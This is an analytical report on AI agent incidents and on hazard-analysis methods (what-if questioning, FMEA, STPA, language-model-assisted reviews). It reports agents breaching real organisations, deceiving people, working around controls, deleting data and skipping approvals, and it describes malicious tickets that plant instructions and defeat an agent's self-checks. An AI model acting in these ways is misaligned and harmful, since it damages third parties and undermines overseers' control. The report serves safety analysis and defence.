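Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The evaluations were misconfigured, so the models could affect more than the test targets, contrary to what was believed. A week later, Meta reported that one of its models had accessed the internet during a test and broken into another organisation's system. Meta blames a mistake by its evaluation partner (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*).

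The UK government's AI Security Institute studied how agents behaved in its own cyber security challenges. According to Kumari's summary, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including attempts to deceive or target real people. There was no lasting harm. The mistaken assumption was that an agent would treat the limits of the challenge as limits on its actions. At that rate, about 8% per run, a team that did five runs would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

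Asking what the agent could affect if the isolation failed would cover all of these cases. Hugging Face and the other organisations had not agreed to any test, so they had no chance to ask this themselves.

### Agent behaviour or misconfigured access

Amazon attributes the December outage entirely to access. It called the involvement of AI a "coincidence" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Some of its employees disagree. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent act without intervention.

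Amazon is right that a person using the same role could also have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to do so. Amazon told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither that statement nor the rebuttal includes figures. A fair comparison would need the number of tasks that people and agents each carried out with similar permissions.

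A later dispute makes Amazon's account harder to assess. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before staff met to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or softened an inconvenient finding, so the wording of such documents is weak evidence either way. GeekWire describes Amazon's public response to the earlier report as "unusually pointed".

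Everyone who assigns blame for these incidents has their own interests to protect. Amazon sells Kiro, Meta was responsible for its model, and Crane had angry customers. Crane blames Cursor and Railway and leaves the model's share of responsibility for a later post. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token process was unclear, but emphasises that nobody told the agent to delete anything.

Misconfigured access does not explain every case. The Meta employee's inbox was open to Hatch on purpose, and the tester had clearly asked to approve an email before it was sent. In OpenAI's evaluation, the agents worked around controls meant to stop them. Behaviour alone does not explain every case either, because the PocketOS agent could have made the same bad decision with a domain-only token and deleted nothing.

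In most of these incidents, the harm required both an unwelcome action and the access to carry it out. Which of the two counts as the cause matters for contracts and compensation. For preventing the next incident, access has the advantage that someone can inspect it beforehand. But behaviour affects which access to inspect first, and permissions an agent inherits from an employee should be among the first.

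A company that settles on one cause may also fix too little. If PocketOS had blamed only the model and switched to another, the token would still have been in the file. If Amazon had only corrected one misconfigured role, other engineers' agents could still have acted without a second approval. Amazon also made peer review mandatory, despite its view that AI had nothing to do with the outage.

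## How many hazards the questions find, with people and with language models

Recorded incidents do not show how often a team would have asked the right question beforehand. Some of the most direct evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared the hazards that separate groups found in the same process. These studies show how much a group of people can overlook, but none concerns an AI agent, and they do not measure how many dangerous permissions a review would catch.

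### Two workshops at one clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT with HFMEA, a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The researchers ran one workshop with each method for a London service whose pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each workshop had five participants: three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. No participant attended both workshops or had used such methods before. Both workshops had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of the clinic's tasks to guide the discussion.

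The SWIFT group asked what would happen if a step departed from normal practice, such as "What if the patient list was not obtained". It found 61 risks in two hours. The HFMEA group looked for ways each step could fail, then scored each failure for likelihood and severity. It found 72 risks in six hours, including half an hour for lunch. Two of the researchers then compared the lists:

| Match on the other list | SWIFT's 61 risks | HFMEA's 72 risks |
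|---|---|---|
| Full | 17 | 16 |
| Partial | 11 | 14 |
| None | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of matches differ between the columns because one risk on one list sometimes corresponded to two on the other. More than half of each list had no counterpart. Deciding what counted as a match took judgement. The two researchers agreed only moderately at first and added the "partial" category for doubtful cases.

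The groups also differed over serious risks. The HFMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and judged them worth further analysis. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk of recording the wrong dose. The SWIFT group picked three risks as especially important. Two of them were also on the HFMEA list, but the HFMEA group had not rated them as high.

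Potts and colleagues conclude that SWIFT appears less effective than HFMEA for clinical processes. The workshops are weak evidence for that, because the HFMEA group had three times as long and nine of the ten participants wanted more time. Part of the argument also relies on feedback that the paper reports inconsistently. According to the text, only HFMEA participants thought their workshop had identified new hazards, but in the table of answers all five SWIFT participants thought so too. The finding that the lists differed is more secure, because the shared facilitators could have carried ideas from the morning's discussion into the later one, which would have made the lists more alike.

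### Estimating what both groups missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If there are few, the pond probably holds many more fish than anyone has caught. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, can be applied to two lists of hazards. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and share m of them, one version of the formula estimates the total as:

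N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Potts and colleagues count each partial match as half a match, which gives 22.5 matches on the SWIFT list and 23 on the HFMEA list. With the average of the two, the formula gives 62 × 73 / 23.75 − 1, or about 190 risks, the total they report. The groups found about 110 different risks between them, so by this estimate both groups missed about 80.

The estimate is illustrative and depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. If only full matches count, the total rises to about 258, of which both groups missed about 141. If partial matches count as full ones, the total is about 150, of which both groups missed 46.

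The formula also assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent, and neither assumption is likely to hold. Some hazards are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. But if the two methods lead people to look for different kinds of hazard, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

The estimate excludes hazards that neither group could have found. The diagram covered only the steps under the clinic's control. Earlier investigations of the service had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the general issue aside because it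 did not fit the structure of the process.

An access map can exclude hazards in the same way. If the support agent's map covers only the company's systems, a team can question every node thoroughly and never ask what happens to customers who received a wrong bill. Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that fall outside the scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change. An access review could list out-of-scope questions at the bottom of the log sheet.

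### Two teams with the same method

The two clinic workshops differed in both method and participants, so either could explain why their lists differed. A study of two teams at hospitals in the same English NHS trust makes it easier to tell these explanations apart, because both teams used FMEA. They examined how staff prescribe, give and monitor the intravenous antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams had divided the process into similar main steps, so they mostly disagreed about what could go wrong within each step.

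Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the teams' results against three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports. Neither list included omitted doses, although they are among the easiest failures to imagine.

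These incidents also provide a rough check on capture-recapture. For two lists of 50 with 17 shared entries, the formula estimates about 144 possible failures. The teams had found 83 of these, or 58%, and had anticipated 59% of the incidents. The close agreement is partly luck, since there were few incidents and most of the missed ones were of a single type. Still, both figures suggest that even two teams together missed a large share of the hazards.

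Incident reports are incomplete. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* (Heideveld‐Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 211 operations in which trained observers recorded 65 deviations per 100 cases. Staff recorded seven per 100 on handwritten cards and one per 100 in the electronic system. A recorded incident can therefore prove that a team missed a hazard, but a listed hazard with no recorded incident may still be real. A company that checks its what-if questions against its agents' incident records faces the same problem.

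The teams' scores were no more reliable than their lists. Shebl and colleagues found little relationship between how often the teams expected a failure and how often staff reported it. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, but staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Under-reporting may explain some of this difference.

FMEA also multiplies scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually on scales of 1 to 10, into a "risk priority number". Shebl and colleagues object that these scales only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. For example, scores of 3, 8 and 8 and scores of 8, 3 and 8 both give 192, but raising the severity by one point adds 64 in the first case and 24 in the second. A team that ranks an agent's chains should therefore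 compare severity, reversibility and time to detect separately instead of multiplying them.

### Why a longer list may not be better

The number of hazards on a list depends partly on how finely the team divides them. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies, three quarters of which used FMEA. For stereotactic radiosurgery, which aims precise beams of radiation at a small target, the reported number of failures ranged from 99 to 409. Some of this variation must reflect real differences between hospitals, but a team can also list one broad failure as five specific ones.

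Comparing different methods by their totals is harder still. One study in the review applied both FMEA and STPA to radiosurgery. FMEA found 132 ways the process could fail, while STPA found 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. STPA found fewer hazards if one counts the unsafe actions and more than three times as many if one counts the scenarios, so one can't tell from the totals which method found more of the real dangers.

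Overlap does not measure accuracy either, because two teams can share a mistaken belief and two very different lists can both be correct. The hospital studies had no complete list of the true hazards to compare against. Heideveld-Chevalking and colleagues also describe a SWIFT study of surgical care that found 102 risks. Its top 20 recommendations covered an estimated 75% of the total risk, but that total could not include risks the group had not thought of.

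Access reviews have an advantage over these studies because engineers can test many of the proposed links. If a team says a token can delete the backups, an engineer can try it on a disposable copy. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method try STPA on one threat, with one or two people, and compare the results with the hazards their current techniques find. A company could run a similar trial with what-if questions. If it also tested the links, it would learn how many of the additional chains were real, but not how many chains everyone had missed.

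Combining sources is probably the easiest improvement. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) had seven people analyse a lung radiotherapy service, then compared their list with two years of local incident reports to produce the final analysis. The support agent's team could similarly compare its log sheet with the company's failed deployments and billing errors, including those from before the company had any agents.

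### A model that proposes questions to people

A language model can help with what-if questioning in three roles. It can propose questions to a human team, simulate what a tool call would do, or be the agent that questions its own next action. The roles differ mainly in who can notice a mistake.

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, measured what language models add when they propose hazards to experts. The study covered the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that automatically plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed it twice, and the larger analysis had listed 290 possible failures. Team members, each using their own prompts, used four models to look for more. The models proposed 190 failures. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 new ones.

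Only three of the 79 exceeded the threshold for high risk, and all three concerned unclear responsibility. In the highest-ranked one, staff skip a manual check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it. Two groups of users in South Africa considered this plausible but said their procedures made it less likely. The same confusion could easily arise with the support agent if the engineer who approves a merge assumes the automatic scan has checked the price file.

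These findings show that models can add to an expert analysis, but not that they do this better than people. The two hospital teams' results suggest that almost any second search would find something new, and Nair and colleagues did not give a fresh group of experts the same task.

The models were much less useful for ranking the failures. Their average severity rating was 7.3 out of 10, compared with the experts' 4.1, and their average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36. They agreed with the experts on which of two failures should rank higher only about 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A team that reads only a model's ten "most serious" questions could therefore miss the ones its own experts would have put first.

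### What happens without an expert

Other studies let a model do the whole analysis. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so a reviewer would have to read about three to five scenarios to find a valid one.

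The difference between the two measures matters to anyone buying such a tool, because a worksheet can contain the right vocabulary and still describe something that cannot happen in that plant. An engineer who knows the plant can discard these scenarios, but a manager who wants a completed form may not notice them. The models also suggested mostly procedural safeguards, such as instructions to operators. The equivalent in an access review would be writing "instruct the agent not to delete data" beside a token that permits deletion.

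The four models in that study included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which were already old when the results appeared, so current models may do better. But in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another systems-based method on their own, and both failed to follow up on their answers to earlier prompts. This matters here because an analysis that does not build on its previous answers will produce many first-order consequences and few third-order ones.

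More structure seems to help. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes using language models to analyze a system whose own language models call other programs. The models doing the analysis worked through a checklist of ways a command can be unsafe. The paper reports that they explored the possibilities systematically, and leaves the decisions to practitioners. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tested a structured workflow on a limited manufacturing case. It identified hazards better than an off-the-shelf model and took experts less effort than a traditional workshop, but its results were less complete than those of experts working alone.

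Simply asking a model again is a less reliable way to improve its answers. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) tested models on STPA with one to four queries. The proportion of answers that were correct (precision) fell steadily as the number of queries rose. Checking the answers afterwards with separate queries removed some of the false ones.

The measured rate of false alarms also depends on the quality of the answer key. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) asked a model which hazards could lead to which losses, in examples from the standard STPA handbook. For a nuclear power plant, the reported percentages imply that the model found all 11 links experts had marked and added three others. For a radiation therapy system, the paper suggests that the model produced too many false positives, but also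 reports that it found some genuine links the experts had missed. A team should therefore ask how the hazard could lead to the loss before rejecting an unexpected link.

### A tool that analysed its own design

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues applied STPA to a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. They point out that such a tool can also cause harm, for instance by citing a safety standard that does not exist or treating one model's verdict as certain.

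In this tool, the model first proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. An ordinary program then creates a blank entry for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command, so the tool does not depend on the model to list every possibility. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The same arrangement would suit a what-if review. With eight newly reachable nodes and eight question categories, the support agent's review would have 64 entries, so neither a tired team nor a language model could skip "emergency shutdown" for the deployment job. However, the program could only create entries for nodes that someone had put on the map.

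When the tool analysed its own design, the results depended greatly on which models it used. Tetteh and colleagues had derived eight safety principles for tools of this kind, such as keeping a log of every request to a model. A pair of Claude models covered all eight, while a pair of older OpenAI models covered three. These counts measure agreement with the researchers' own list, and a program produced them by searching the analyses for certain words. No safety experts have independently scored the analyses.

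Individual models also differed widely, with four models producing between 48 and 248 unsafe commands from the same description and settings. Repeated runs of a single model were more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 128 in each of three runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 253 with a standard deviation of about 17. But a model can overlook the same hazard every time, so consistent results do not show that an analysis is complete.

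One of the study's results shows why tests need to be repeated. In an early run, the tool seemed to mention more of the eight principles as its instructions became stricter. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated the test under more controlled conditions, this pattern disappeared, and the tool mentioned the most principles when it had no special instructions.

In a separate test, specific instructions changed how the tool behaved. The test used 20 requests meant to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a citation or leaving out a type of unsafe command. When the model received 21 rules about how to do STPA, its average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 on a scale from 0 to 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. A team that wants a model's help with what-if questions should therefore give it the questions to ask and the evidence to demand, not just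 tell it to be careful.

The description of the system also limits what a model can find. Tetteh and colleagues tried descriptions of 66, 227 and 490 words that covered the same components in increasing detail. The shortest did not mention that the tool compares several models' answers, and the resulting analysis missed the hazard connected with that comparison. The analysis based on the longest covered all eight principles, partly because the longer description led the models to write more.

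Models can still infer some dangers that a description leaves out. The researchers also gave the stronger pair of models a description of an assistant that reviews proposed code changes and controls whether they can be merged. The description did not mention planted instructions, but the models inferred that the assistant must treat code from outsiders as untrusted. A model that reviewed the support agent would probably identify malicious tickets as a danger too, because that danger is common to many agents. But it could not infer that this company's deployment token can delete the backups unless someone gave it the token's scope.

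### A model that simulates a tool call

In the second role, a model predicts what a tool would do before the agent calls it. For example, it might predict that a proposed deletion would remove one test volume and change nothing else. The agent can then go ahead, or the system can ask a person first. Simulation is attractive because it can explore dangerous actions without affecting real systems.

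Predicting effects is difficult even with good information, as Zhang and colleagues found with programming workflows. Their predictions improved when they could read the project's configuration, and a simulating model likewise needs information about the particular system. A model given a token described as "for managing domains" and a request to delete a volume may well predict that the provider will refuse, as a sensibly designed provider would, but that prediction would have been wrong at PocketOS.

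Wrongly predicting safety is much more dangerous than wrongly predicting harm. If the model wrongly predicts a disaster, someone spends a few minutes checking, but if it wrongly predicts that nothing will happen, people may rely on that prediction and skip a check they would otherwise have made. A company can therefore use predictions of harm as a source of questions, but it should not allow an action because the model predicted it would be safe.

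Asking for several possible outcomes is also better than asking for the most likely one. For the support agent's merge, a model might list a successful update, a failed deployment, and a deployment that runs a stranger's code. The team can then look up what each outcome requires. If the team can run an actual test, such as merging into a disposable repository with a copy of the deployment job and a similarly scoped token, it should use the test result instead of the simulation.

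### An agent that questions its own next action

An agent can also ask itself "What if this goes wrong?" before each tool call. This takes little compute and may catch carelessness. For example, if the agent has read that the billing agent uses the price file, the question may remind it of this before it edits the file.

The question is much less useful when the agent's belief about its access is false. Suppose the agent wrongly believes a token works only in the test environment. It asks what would happen if it used the token to delete a volume, and answers that it would lose some test data. The reasoning is sound, but it starts from the same false belief as the original plan. Asking again will probably produce the same answer, perhaps with more confidence.

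Suppose, for illustration, that an agent holds a dangerous false belief about its access in one task out of 100. A separate check that looks up the token's real scope and catches 90% of these errors leaves one undetected error in 1,000 tasks. If the agent instead checks its plan against its own belief, it misses nearly all of these errors, and the rate of undetected errors stays close to one in 100.

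The tool in Tetteh and colleagues' self-analysis examined a written description of its own design, not an action it was about to take, so the study does not measure this role. Yao and colleagues came closer to measuring it. In their tests, models following planted instructions usually filled in a deletion tool's confirmation setting themselves, even though the extra step gave them a chance to reconsider.

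Planted instructions are another problem for self-questioning. If the support agent decides to merge a stranger's code because of a malicious ticket, that ticket is still in the agent's context when it asks whether the merge is safe. The attacker can also write an answer to that question into the ticket, such as a false statement that an engineer has already approved the change.

A second model could do the checking, but giving it different information matters more than using a different model. If it receives only the agent's summary, it will inherit the agent's errors. It should receive the proposed change, the access map and the token's current scope from the system that issued the token, without the ticket's text or the agent's explanation. Even then, the stranger's code may contain instructions aimed at the second model. The deployment job's token should therefore be unable to delete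 the database even if both models approve the merge.
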